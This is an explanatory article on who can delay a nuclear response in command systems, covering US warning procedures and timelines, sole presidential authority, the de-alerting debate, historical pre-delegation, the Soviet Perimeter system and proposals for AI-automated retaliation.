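# Who may delay a military response: command authority, false alarms and AI-assisted warning

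## How a missile warning reaches a decision, and who can hold it up

In a military command system, authority to delay is the recognised power to hold back a report of an attack, withhold consent to a response, postpone the response, or recall it after it has been ordered. This authority matters most for nuclear weapons. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and both countries have forces that can fire back before it lands. They keep satellites, radars and command posts on permanent watch. These, together with the communication links, people and procedures that carry warnings up and orders down, make up a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

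Much of what is publicly known about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) concerns the United States, where only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Analysts call this rule sole authority. But a warning passes through many officers and computers before it reaches the president, and other officers handle any order the president gives.

A warning system can fail in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, a warning of an attack that is not happening, and leaders may respond and start a war. Or there can be a missed attack, a real one that leaders fail to recognise or to respond to in time. Reducing the risk of one error usually increases the risk of the other. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explained that a satellite sensitive enough to catch every launch also picks up heat sources in the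 atmosphere and on the ground that look like rockets. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, conceded in a 2011 instruction that operators can adjust the rate of mistaken reports but never eliminate them. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, notes that for short-range missiles fired at forces in a region, STRATCOM wants the fastest possible report and accepts more false ones. For an attack on North America it demands "unambiguous" warning, a standard Hayes considers close to delusional because real information is normally degraded.

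The weapons themselves must meet a similar double demand, which specialists call "always/never". They must always work when the president orders their use (positive control) and never otherwise (negative control). John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, writes that the system must assure both even under the stress of a nuclear crisis. STRATCOM quantifies positive control. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes a testing regime in which the armed services estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. One radio link between command aircraft and missile silos counts as satisfactory at 99 per cent connectivity and as unacceptable below 96. When STRATCOM estimates whether a weapon will reach its target, however, it assumes that the order was a proper one. A power to delay mostly helps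 prevent improper use, but its opponents fear it could keep the weapons from working when the president orders their use.

### From the satellite to NORAD's assessment

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, the analyst Bruce Blair (2019) worked out a minute-by-minute sequence for a missile launched from Russia, though his times are an outsider's estimates. About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust from the rocket's engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. The data go straight to warning teams at several posts, including STRATCOM, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center (NMCC) and NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

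Computers and operators then sort the signal in three stages, which STRATCOM calls detection, discrimination and notification. The team first separates a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare, then uses features such as location and direction to judge whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies, and finally tells the command centres. In the regional warning network, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as entering the release command twice. Hayes points out that the site commander may drop the requirement for a second action in a crisis.

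Radar provides an independent check. It tracks the missile itself, whereas the satellite detects only heat, so a glare that triggers a false satellite warning leaves no track on the radar. Specialists call agreement between two physically different sensors dual phenomenology. For a missile from Russia, Blair estimates that radar confirmation comes ten to fifteen minutes after launch, but NORAD and STRATCOM must report a first level of confidence (none, medium or high) at minute four. The president can therefore be on the phone before the radar has detected anything.

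Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a stricter rule, under which an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. The record of 1979 and 1980 fits Blair's looser account, at least for the early stages of an alarm. In October 1979 a single radar in Oregon registered a falling rocket body as a submarine missile, and that was enough to bring senior officers onto a call.

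### The three conferences

Officers at the command posts hold up to three telephone conferences, each with more senior participants than the last, to decide what the data mean. The best public description of this process dates from 1980. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction includes a National Event conference and a National Threat conference, which apparently replaced the older calls.

A missile display conference linked the duty officers of NORAD, the NMCC, the NMCC's alternate site and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the bomber and missile force whose role STRATCOM later took over. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, the NMCC started the call while NORAD's command director questioned the sensor sites. The conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about possible threats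 to North America in 1979, then 2,159 and 69 in the first half of 1980.

If he thinks a threat is possible, the NMCC convenes a threat assessment conference. This brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they can order first steps to protect the forces, such as readying aircraft for take-off. Hart and Goldwater listed only four of these conferences, compared with 147 display conferences on possible threats. One of the four, in March 1980, followed a Soviet training launch whose predicted impact area included Alaska and part of Oregon, and it lasted five minutes, according to the National Security Archive. A threat assessment conference does not always mean that alarm is growing. In June 1980, the NMCC's duty officer called one to close an incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack.

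The last stage is the missile attack conference, which can bring in the president. Under a White House notification table from February 1977, released by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, a medium or high assessment from NORAD immediately turned a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference. According to the table, the NMCC convened the call; according to the Archive's history, NORAD's commander initiated it. Both accounts could be right if his assessment triggered the call and the NMCC placed it. The president did not join automatically. The most senior person on the line decided whether the situation required him. When Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980, the United States had never held a missile attack conference.

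### The president, the order and the launch

In Blair's sequence, the call reaches the president between minutes four and nine. STRATCOM's commander then has about a minute to describe the threat, explain the options for retaliation and their expected consequences (mainly Russian civilian deaths), and recommend an option. About a dozen senior advisers and commanders, including the defence secretary, may be on the line. Some have failed to connect in time in both exercises and real events, and those who do connect only listen unless the president asks for their views.

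The president has until about minute seventeen to choose an option. He then tells the NMCC his choice and proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. The NMCC turns the choice into a very short coded message, which contains the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons, and sends it directly to submarines, missile crews and bombers. The crews check the message against authentication codes they hold, unlock their missiles and send the launch signal.

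| Step | Minutes after launch (Blair's estimates) | Who can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the exhaust | 1 | Operators who judge the signal to be noise |
| First confidence report | 4 | NORAD's commander and warning teams |
| Call to the president | 4–9 | The NMCC, the defence secretary or the senior officer on the line |
| Briefing | 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander, through what he reports and recommends |
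| Radar confirmation | 10–15 | Warning teams, if the radars show nothing |
| Decision | 10–17 | The president |
| Authentication and order | 17–20 | NMCC officers, if the codes do not match or the order looks unlawful |
| Crews check and unlock | 20–22 | Crews, if the message fails authentication |
| Silo missiles leave | 22–27 | Nobody |
| First Russian warheads land | 27–30 | Nobody |

Decision time, the period between the assessment and the last moment a leader can act, is about seven minutes by this estimate. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) put it at less than ten. The silo missiles take five minutes to launch, so the last of them leaves at minute 27, and the first warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30. A president who took even three or four minutes longer would risk losing some of the missiles on the ground.

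Launching from a submarine close to the coast roughly halves a missile's flight time, to about fifteen minutes. Blair gives no sequence for that case, but on a rough sum of his intervals, the ten minutes up to the end of the briefing and the five from the president's choice to the first silo launch take up the whole flight, leaving no time to decide. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which draws on earlier models, similarly gives decision times ranging from half an hour for a land-based missile, on optimistic assumptions, down to effectively zero for a submarine missile fired from nearby. Officers might save a little time because coastal radars should detect such a missile within minutes, and in 1980 those radars and the satellites fed all four command posts directly, without a relay through NORAD. But this would be unlikely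 to save more than two or three minutes, and nobody outside the system can check the figures.

The deadline is tightest for the silo missiles and for the command posts and communication links that carry the order. In Blair's sequence, American submarines begin firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers do not release their weapons for eight to twelve hours.

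### Launch on warning, launch under attack and ride-out

A state that wants to retaliate must choose how much evidence to wait for. Under launch on warning, it fires before impact on evidence from one type of sensor. Under launch under attack, it waits until two types of sensor agree, but still fires before most of the warheads have landed. A state that rides out an attack retaliates only afterwards. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the first two this way, though many writers use "launch on warning" loosely for any launch before impact.

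On Blair's timeline, a president who ordered a launch at minute ten, right after the briefing and with only satellite data, would be launching on warning. A president who waited for radar data and gave the order at minute seventeen would be launching under attack. Waiting leaves less time to think but protects against any fault confined to one kind of sensor.

It is uncertain which posture the United States and Russia would follow, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that planners on both sides deliberately maintain the uncertainty. Their model assumes that each country requires a warning from two sensors in calm periods but only one in a crisis. If so, both countries drop the second check just when their leaders are most likely to believe an alarm. The pressure to fire early came partly from the war plans. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that American planners marked Soviet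 and then Chinese command centres, missile bases and airfields as "time urgent" targets, to be destroyed rapidly. The pressure also came from a theory of deterrence in which an enemy had to expect retaliation even after a massive surprise attack.

### Formal and practical power to delay

Only the president, who may always wait for more information or choose a delayed response, has the formal power to postpone. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no one's agreement to give the order, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication but not in the chain of command. According to Blair, an order to launch missiles cannot be reversed once it has gone out. If bombers are sent instead, there are still hours to change the decision.

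NORAD's commander has no say over retaliation, but he formally decides whether the data show an attack, and if he finds none, the alarm goes no further. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping this judgement separate from responsibility for the response, because the two tasks require different thinking under extreme pressure. If Blair is right, that separation has since weakened. He wrote that STRATCOM had become steadily more involved in assessing attacks and notifying the president, and that its commander might phone the president directly, even on a mobile. The officer who recommends a strike would then also be the first to report the attack, and the call might not include an independent person who could have held up the alarm.

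Everyone else's power to delay a response is practical and depends on what they do with information. An operator can decide that a reading is too odd to pass on. The NMCC may seek the defence secretary's approval before it contacts the president, which takes time if the secretary is hard to find. If he is unavailable, it may contact the president without it. Officers who receive the order must obey it only if it is legal and comes from a competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. People can cause a great deal of delay in these ways, but they have little recognised right to do so, and an officer who does may have to answer for it later.

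Software can also delay or speed up reports. According to Saltini and colleagues, the United States has already automated several steps. Software classifies a signal and raises an alert when it passes a preset threshold, combines the sensor data into an assessment of the attack, tracks the readiness of the forces, and composes the coded order once a human has decided. None of this software can decide to launch. But whoever sets the threshold decides in advance which signals may be held back, because an officer may never see a signal that falls below it. Procedures for people can also build in delay or remove it. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of attack. After the false alarms of that month, he had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data first, under most conditions.

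There are five main views on what to do with these powers. Defenders of the American rule want one leader to be able to order an immediate launch that nobody can block. Others would decide in advance, either by authorizing commanders to fire under stated conditions or by building a machine to do it. Under a third proposal, the leader could order retaliation during the attack, but the order would take effect only hours later and could be cancelled until then. Critics who distrust any single decision-maker would require more people to consent. Supporters of the fifth view hope that using AI in warning and decision support will recover some of the missing minutes, while opponents expect the same tools to add new errors and make everyone act faster.

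## The case for one leader who can launch at once

Defenders of the American rule want a single elected civilian, who answers to the public, to hold the power to order nuclear use. They also want some missiles ready to launch within minutes of that order. The president need not launch them early, but in the defenders' view an enemy planning a surprise attack should not be able to count on a delay. If the enemy knew the response would take hours, it might think it could destroy the missiles, or the leaders and communication links that control them, before anyone could fire.

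The two claims are separable, because a president could have sole authority over forces that take a day to prepare, and a committee could in principle control missiles that launch in minutes. The shortage of time connects them. Blair's sequence leaves about seven minutes for a decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, even the members of Congress who question sole authority accept that a president under nuclear attack could not consult them.

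### What the law gives the president and the advisers

The Congressional Research Service traces sole authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The authority covers starting a nuclear war as well as answering an attack, because the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The main legal limit is the law of armed conflict, which requires that an attack be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid disproportionate civilian harm.

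In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead STRATCOM, whether the president should remain the sole authority. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he answered "Yes" and gave no reasons. The committee's question had included two reasons, that the rule preserves civilian control of the military and that it allows a timely response to an attack. Civilian control is a reason to keep the power away from generals, but requiring a second civilian's consent would preserve it too. Only the need for speed favours a single person, and speed matters most when missiles are already on their way. The official rationale is therefore weaker for a first strike, which a president would usually have time to discuss.

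By statute, the chain of command runs from the president through the defence secretary to commanders such as the head of STRATCOM, but this does not give the secretary a veto. The Congressional Research Service describes the secretary's possible part in a launch as confirming that the order came from the president, and an officer at the NMCC can do that instead. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs has a similar role. In his 2021 memo to Congress, Milley, then chairman, wrote that he would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its implications.

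STRATCOM's commander probably has more influence than either of them. At Correll's hearing, a senator told him that he would be the president's principal adviser on nuclear deterrence (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025). His command also writes the plans the president chooses from, and the president may ask for a different one only if there is time to prepare it. Correll wrote that his advice would probably take into account the president's objectives, the state of the forces, and the consequences of using nuclear weapons compared with not using them. The commander can therefore recommend waiting or offer options that make it easier, but he cannot insist on it.

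### Why supporters say the president can already wait

The Biden administration's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (Department of Defense, 2022) stated that the United States could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could withstand an initial strike. It also rejected the common description of the silo missiles as on "hair trigger" alert, citing several layers of control over them. The administration expected the sensors to give the president enough time to gather information, and full deliberation to be possible in "the most plausible scenarios". That last assurance leaves out the hardest case, a large surprise attack, which officials consider unlikely. The estimates of seven or ten minutes assume such an attack, and the option to launch promptly exists mainly for it.

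Supporters outside government also argue that nothing requires a president to launch when sensors show incoming missiles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. The president could instead rely on submarines that might survive the attack, or on bombers that had left their bases earlier in the crisis. The supporters whom the Congressional Research Service cites add that no president today would be likely to take an ambiguous warning for an all-out Russian attack. They think having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence because the president can choose the response that fits the attack.

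If the forces can survive a first strike, it is less obvious why any of them must be able to launch before it lands. Officials point to the effect on the enemy's calculations. Correll opposed lowering the alert level of the silo missiles because they are the most responsive and most widely dispersed part of the nuclear force. In his view, they complicate any plan to attack the United States and deter every strike on its nuclear forces short of a full-scale attack on the country. In April 2026 Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence, made a similar case to a House subcommittee. In *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec* (2026), he described the silo missiles as an "impossibly high bar" for anyone hoping to destroy the American arsenal, but he did not mention launch under attack.

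Much of this argument supports having the silos, regardless of how quickly their missiles can launch. An enemy would have to hit the same scattered silos whether the missiles needed five minutes to launch or five hours. A faster launch makes it more likely that the silos will be empty when the enemy's warheads arrive. That could matter to a planner who needs near-certainty, but neither Correll nor Kadlec offered evidence that Russian or Chinese planners think this way. Kadlec also called the silo missiles "highly survivable". If he is right, which a later section examines, the president has less reason to fire them early.

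### The American position in 2026

The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) is the most detailed recent statement of policy. It summarises President Biden's guidance for war planning. Biden reaffirmed sole authority and kept the ability to launch under attack, again without depending on it. He also told the Pentagon to continue to give priority to reducing "any potential pressure" to launch during an attack. This is the closest the government has come to accepting the critics' point that having the option to launch can create pressure to use it, even when nobody is obliged to.

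The Trump administration has been less explicit. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence for policy, told the Senate in March 2026 that he would not conduct a formal posture review because he considered the one from Trump's first term, in 2018, sufficient (*US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026). The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review". In August Colby said that this included another look at the guidance on using nuclear weapons, particularly the responsibilities of STRATCOM's commander and the authorities of the defence secretary (*Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, Breaking Defense, 2026). The review could therefore change what the president's advisers do during an attack, though Colby's remark does not suggest any change to the president's sole authority.

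Officials have said more about the weapons than about the timing of their use. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that the review will recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Colby also wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy much of an enemy's nuclear force. That could indirectly affect how long a president has to decide. Weapons that must destroy enemy missiles on the ground have to be launched quickly, so a smaller role for damage limitation would remove one military reason for haste.

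### Type A and Type B risk

The official documents give little space to the drawbacks of making forces slower. Christopher Ford, a former US envoy on nuclear nonproliferation, discusses them in more detail in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), a paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He distinguishes two kinds of risk: Type A, that a leader deliberately chooses to use nuclear weapons, and Type B, that a false alarm or an accident leads to their use.

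A leader can make the Type A choice without expecting to gain anything, if waiting looks even worse. Ford's example is Japan's attack on the American fleet in 1941. Japanese leaders knew the United States would be a dangerous enemy, but they expected economic strangulation to defeat them if they did nothing. The leader of a nuclear state who believed that an enemy was about to strike and destroy most of the state's weapons might reason the same way.

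Ford thinks that any nuclear arsenal carries both risks, and that the two sides in the debate differ mainly over which one worries them more. They disagree most clearly about de-alerting, which means altering the weapons or their procedures so that a launch takes hours, days or longer, for example by storing the warheads apart from the missiles. De-alerting greatly reduces Type B risk, because if nothing can launch for several hours, people will know whether an alarm is real before they can act on it.

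Sceptics reply that de-alerting would increase Type A risk, and Ford sets out their reasoning. Suppose two states have de-alerted all their weapons and then enter a serious crisis. Each fears that the other will be ready first, so each has a reason to start preparing its weapons early. When one side starts, the other notices but cannot tell whether it is taking a precaution or preparing to attack. Whichever side finishes first has usable weapons while its opponent does not, so it has a reason to strike before it loses that advantage. De-alerting would give leaders more time after a missile warning but less time earlier in the crisis, when they might otherwise have negotiated without readying their forces. Ford compares this with 1914, when Germany thought it had to act before Russia finished mobilising.

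Inspections would not necessarily help. A country that can see the other's weapons clearly will learn of any preparations at once and may hurry to match them, while one that cannot may suspect cheating and secretly keep some of its own weapons ready. The two forces would also have to return to readiness at the same speed, which is hard to arrange when one country relies more on submarines and the other more on land-based missiles.

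The argument has persuaded governments. Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to take nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert, but his administration kept the existing alert levels in its 2010 posture review, arguing that an enemy might attack before the weapons were ready again. Even Blair, a leading advocate of de-alerting, accepted that a "breakneck" race to restore readiness would be unstable, but he thought a few forces already on alert, together with stored weapons that an enemy could not destroy, would keep a crisis stable.

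The United States and Russia have generally kept their forces as ready as technology allowed, so the case that they would race dangerously to make weapons ready again rests on analogy and reasoning about incentives. In 1991 Washington and Moscow took thousands of warheads off high alert, but Ford discounts this as a precedent because they mostly no longer wanted those weapons and kept other forces ready. The race would also be much less dangerous if the slower side had enough weapons that the faster side could not destroy. The argument concerns weapons that take time to prepare, so it has less force against a proposal to keep the missiles ready but have the president's order take effect hours later. An enemy would still know the response would be late, but neither side would need to rush its warheads back onto its missiles.

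### An option that expires in minutes

Ford distinguishes being able to launch before impact from having a policy of doing so. He uses "launch on warning" in the loose sense, and finds that American strategists have long disliked it as a policy. Senator William Fulbright, who opposed missile defences, once recommended the certainty of an immediate launch as a better deterrent. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected that this would make war by mistake more likely. Herman Kahn, another strategist with a hawkish reputation, called relying on launch on warning "irresponsible". Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence under Ronald Reagan, told Congress in 1982 that it had never been American policy and that a president should not have to make such a decision in a few minutes.

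Critics answer that the distinction may disappear once missiles seem to be on their way. Ford reports Blair's argument that the command posts and communication links were too vulnerable to manage a large retaliation after an attack. A president who waited might lose the ability to carry out the war plan, and everyone advising the president would know it. Blair thought that, because of this pressure, both sides in the Cold War expected mainly to launch before impact, whatever their declared policies were. He did not claim that officers would override a leader who decided to wait. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* welcomes the 2022 statement that the president can wait until after an attack, but similarly objects that the whole force is still set up to allow a decision in ten minutes.

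Kahn also doubted that quick launch would deter very well. An enemy might find a way to deceive the sensors, or might not believe that a president would start a nuclear war on a warning that could be wrong. Supporters can reply that even a small chance of hitting empty silos makes a disarming strike less attractive. But if a small chance is enough to deter an attack, it is hard to see why the United States needs to be able to launch so much of its silo force so quickly.

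The supporters' main reply to Blair is that removing the option takes a choice away from the president without removing the danger. In a real attack, the warheads would still arrive and the command posts would still be vulnerable. Ford would therefore keep the option and reduce the reasons for using it. This argument is persuasive for a real attack, since a president who cannot launch is no safer than one who decides not to. It fails for a false alarm, because no warheads are coming and the only danger is that the president will launch, which removing the option would prevent. The case for keeping prompt launch therefore depends on the Type A risk of giving it up being greater than the Type B risk of keeping it, and Ford does not measure either.

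His own proposals were better missile defences and command links that would survive an attack, so that a president would lose less by waiting. He expected these to reduce Type B risk without significantly increasing Type A risk. The United States is now pursuing both. Kadlec listed new communications satellites and replacements for the airborne command posts among the Pentagon's current programmes, and the government is developing a national missile shield called Golden Dome.

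The shield may have a higher Type A cost than Ford expected. Correll wrote that Russia and China were developing weapons meant to defeat American missile defences, and that China's confidence in its new weapons might affect its decisions about nuclear strikes. Survivable command links seem less likely to provoke such a response, and they directly address the vulnerability Blair identified. But Correll expects modernising the nuclear forces and their command system to take decades, and until then presidents will have to rely partly on the older links.

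## The case for deciding in advance, by delegation or by machine

A leader who doubts that the command links would survive an attack can decide on retaliation in advance. Under pre-delegation, commanders have permission to use nuclear weapons in stated conditions, usually when they cannot reach the leader. A machine can also detect that an attack has happened and pass on the authority to launch. In either case, an enemy would gain little by killing the leader. The leader could then wait out an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and the leader died before ordering it.

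Permission given in advance removes only one reason for haste. On Blair's timeline, a president who waits also risks losing the silo missiles, which such permission does not protect. The leader gains time if a commander may fire only after nuclear explosions have cut that commander off from the capital. But if the commander may fire as soon as an attack looks imminent, the response can begin before the leader has decided anything. American presidents approved both kinds of permission.

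### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In April 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorization that also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the country. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* summarises an early draft, which limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately. Officials then spent more than two years turning the authorization into detailed instructions.

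The officers who received this authority included the heads of SAC, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, lists the attacks that would justify using this authority, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a major assault on large American forces overseas. For attacks on forces overseas, the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. If the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first.

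The commander of Strategic Air Command (SAC) could act only when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a partly censored copy of his instructions. His permission lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor, and he had to make sure he did not assume it "through accident or misinformation". The president still decided whether to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States, unless immediate communication between him and the Pentagon had become impossible.

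The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, published by the State Department, allowed the commander to assume that the United States was under attack only after he had established that communication was impossible. He had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them when necessary to find out whether an attack had occurred. He also had to warn the crews of his manned retaliatory forces that a recall might reach them before they arrived in the target area, an option that did not exist for missiles.

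Eisenhower worried about how far down the chain of command the authority might go. The 1957 authorization could extend to the commanders of individual armies, fleets and air forces, but by December 1958 he wanted nobody to pass it to officers at that level without his specific approval, according to the National Security Archive. At a meeting in June 1958, he had said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allied governments would find out anyway and restrict the weapons or expel the American forces.

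### What Kennedy and Johnson kept, and what changed in 1968

President Kennedy left the instructions in force, and in March 1964 President Johnson approved an updated version that he understood to be essentially the same. That September his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, described four emergencies that they covered:

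- Against a nuclear attack from air or space, or an imminent missile attack from the sea, commanders could use nuclear weapons on military targets in the air or at sea. They did not have to contact the president if the delay would prevent them from stopping the attack.
- After a nuclear attack on the United States, they had to make every effort to reach him. If they failed, they could attack the Soviet Union.
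- After a major assault on American forces at sea or abroad, they had to make every effort "consistent with the preservation" of their command. They could then strike the attacking forces but not the Soviet Union itself.

In air and sea defence, the purpose of pre-delegation was to save the minutes that a call to the president would take, rather than to protect his time to think. Bundy linked this latitude to Eisenhower's belief that the decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces. The week before, Johnson had said in a campaign speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy thought this inaccurate and advised him to acknowledge the exceptions, but Johnson never did.

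By 1968 President Johnson's advisers had found a more serious problem in the standing orders, codenamed "Furtherance", which applied if an attack killed the president or nobody could find him. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record the defence secretary, Clark Clifford, telling Johnson that the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Clifford recommended directing the response at one country or the other, allowing a limited response in case the attack was small or accidental, and answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. "This was dangerous," the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the existing plan. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

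Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, interprets the record to mean that the old orders applied even if the first strike was an accident and regardless of which country was responsible. Bundy's summary mentioned retaliation only against the Soviet Union. Burr suspects that the 1964 instructions lacked an explicit provision for sparing China, but many of the papers remain censored. If he is right, the commanders would have had much less flexibility than the president, who could by then exempt individual countries from the main war plan.

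It is not publicly known whether any pre-delegation survives. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who claimed that some elements still existed. Burr suggests that plans to keep the government running, which would help a legal successor take over, may have replaced pre-delegation.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

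The Soviet Union gave part of the task to a machine called Perimeter, often known in the West as Dead Hand, which went into service in 1985. Officials would have to turn it on, presumably in a crisis. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, Perimeter would then monitor seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the sensors registered one, it would check whether any communication links to the General Staff, the Soviet military high command, still worked.

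A working link meant that someone who could order a counterattack was probably alive, so Perimeter would shut down if there were no further signs of attack for fifteen minutes to an hour. If the links were dead, it would immediately transfer launch authority to the people on duty in a protected bunker. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that three officers were stationed there. The final step was to fire command missiles, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles. Those nuclear missiles could then launch even if their own crews were dead.

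*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) calls the system semiautonomous because a person in the bunker received the authority. In Beudot's description, the officers have a less definite part in the launch. RAND, the American research organisation, describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or live commands from national leaders. These accounts are compatible if the crew was the only human check left. It is unclear how free the officers were to refuse or wait, and what they could have learned about the attack from inside the bunker.

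Two Soviet insiders, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, told *Wired* that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own side. In the passage reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, they say that guaranteed retaliation would keep an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early in a crisis. Zheleznyakov said the point was to "cool down all these hotheads". A leader with an ambiguous warning could turn Perimeter on and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions, so Perimeter would not launch.

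The order of the steps supports their account, since Perimeter responded to explosions and not to warnings. The secrecy around it does too, because a machine cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it, but it can reassure the leaders who own it. However, the Soviet Union kept most things about its nuclear forces secret, and both men were describing the system's purpose long afterwards. Even if they were right about what the designers intended, that does not show that any Soviet leader would have felt calmer.

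Perimeter also could not replace missiles that had been destroyed. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said that by the time the modernised system worked, Russia could launch only the few weapons that had survived the first strike. A Soviet leader who expected to lose most of his silos would still have had a strong reason to launch on warning. Perimeter probably did more to ease leaders' fear of dying before they could give the order than their fear of losing the weapons.

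### Britain's letters and North Korea's law

Each new British prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, giving instructions in advance in case an attack destroys the government. A commander opens his letter only if he concludes that this has happened and that he can reach neither the prime minister nor a designated deputy. The letter can reportedly order retaliation, forbid it, leave it to the commander's judgement or place the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

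The arrangement guarantees a decision but not retaliation, so an enemy has to plan for both possibilities. It also puts little pressure on anyone to act quickly, because a submarine hidden at sea does not have to fire within minutes to save its missiles. Its commander can spend hours or longer checking whether the government still exists.

North Korea's arrangement gives its officers much less time. Article 3 of its 2022 nuclear policy law requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack threatens the nuclear command system. Perimeter needed signs of a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact. As quoted in Bulin's *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, the North Korean clause requires neither, so a conventional attack on a headquarters might be enough to trigger a strike.

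North Korea also revised its constitution in March 2026. Bulin reports that Article 89 now gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim Jong Un, as head of state, and lets him delegate their use to a nuclear command whose members he appoints. According to Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*, the government published the full text only in November, and the text confirmed earlier reports that the revision strengthened his authority.

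Some news reports in May treated the automatic strike as part of the new constitution. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026) did so even though it cited Article 3 of the nuclear policy law as the source. Bulin distinguishes the constitutional change from the automatic strike clause, and thinks the change was probably a response to the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February. Those events might explain Article 89, but the automatic strike clause is more than three years older.

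Bulin describes both the law and the constitution as giving the task to people, and he mentions no sensors or computers, so "automatically" does not have to mean by machine. The clause may discourage an enemy from trying to kill Kim. But officers who mistakenly believed that such an attack had begun would have a legal duty to launch at once, even though a short wait might show them their mistake.

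### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In 2019 two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the pair reasoned that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike might disable the American command system before the president could use it. An enemy who knew a machine would retaliate anyway would have less reason to strike first.

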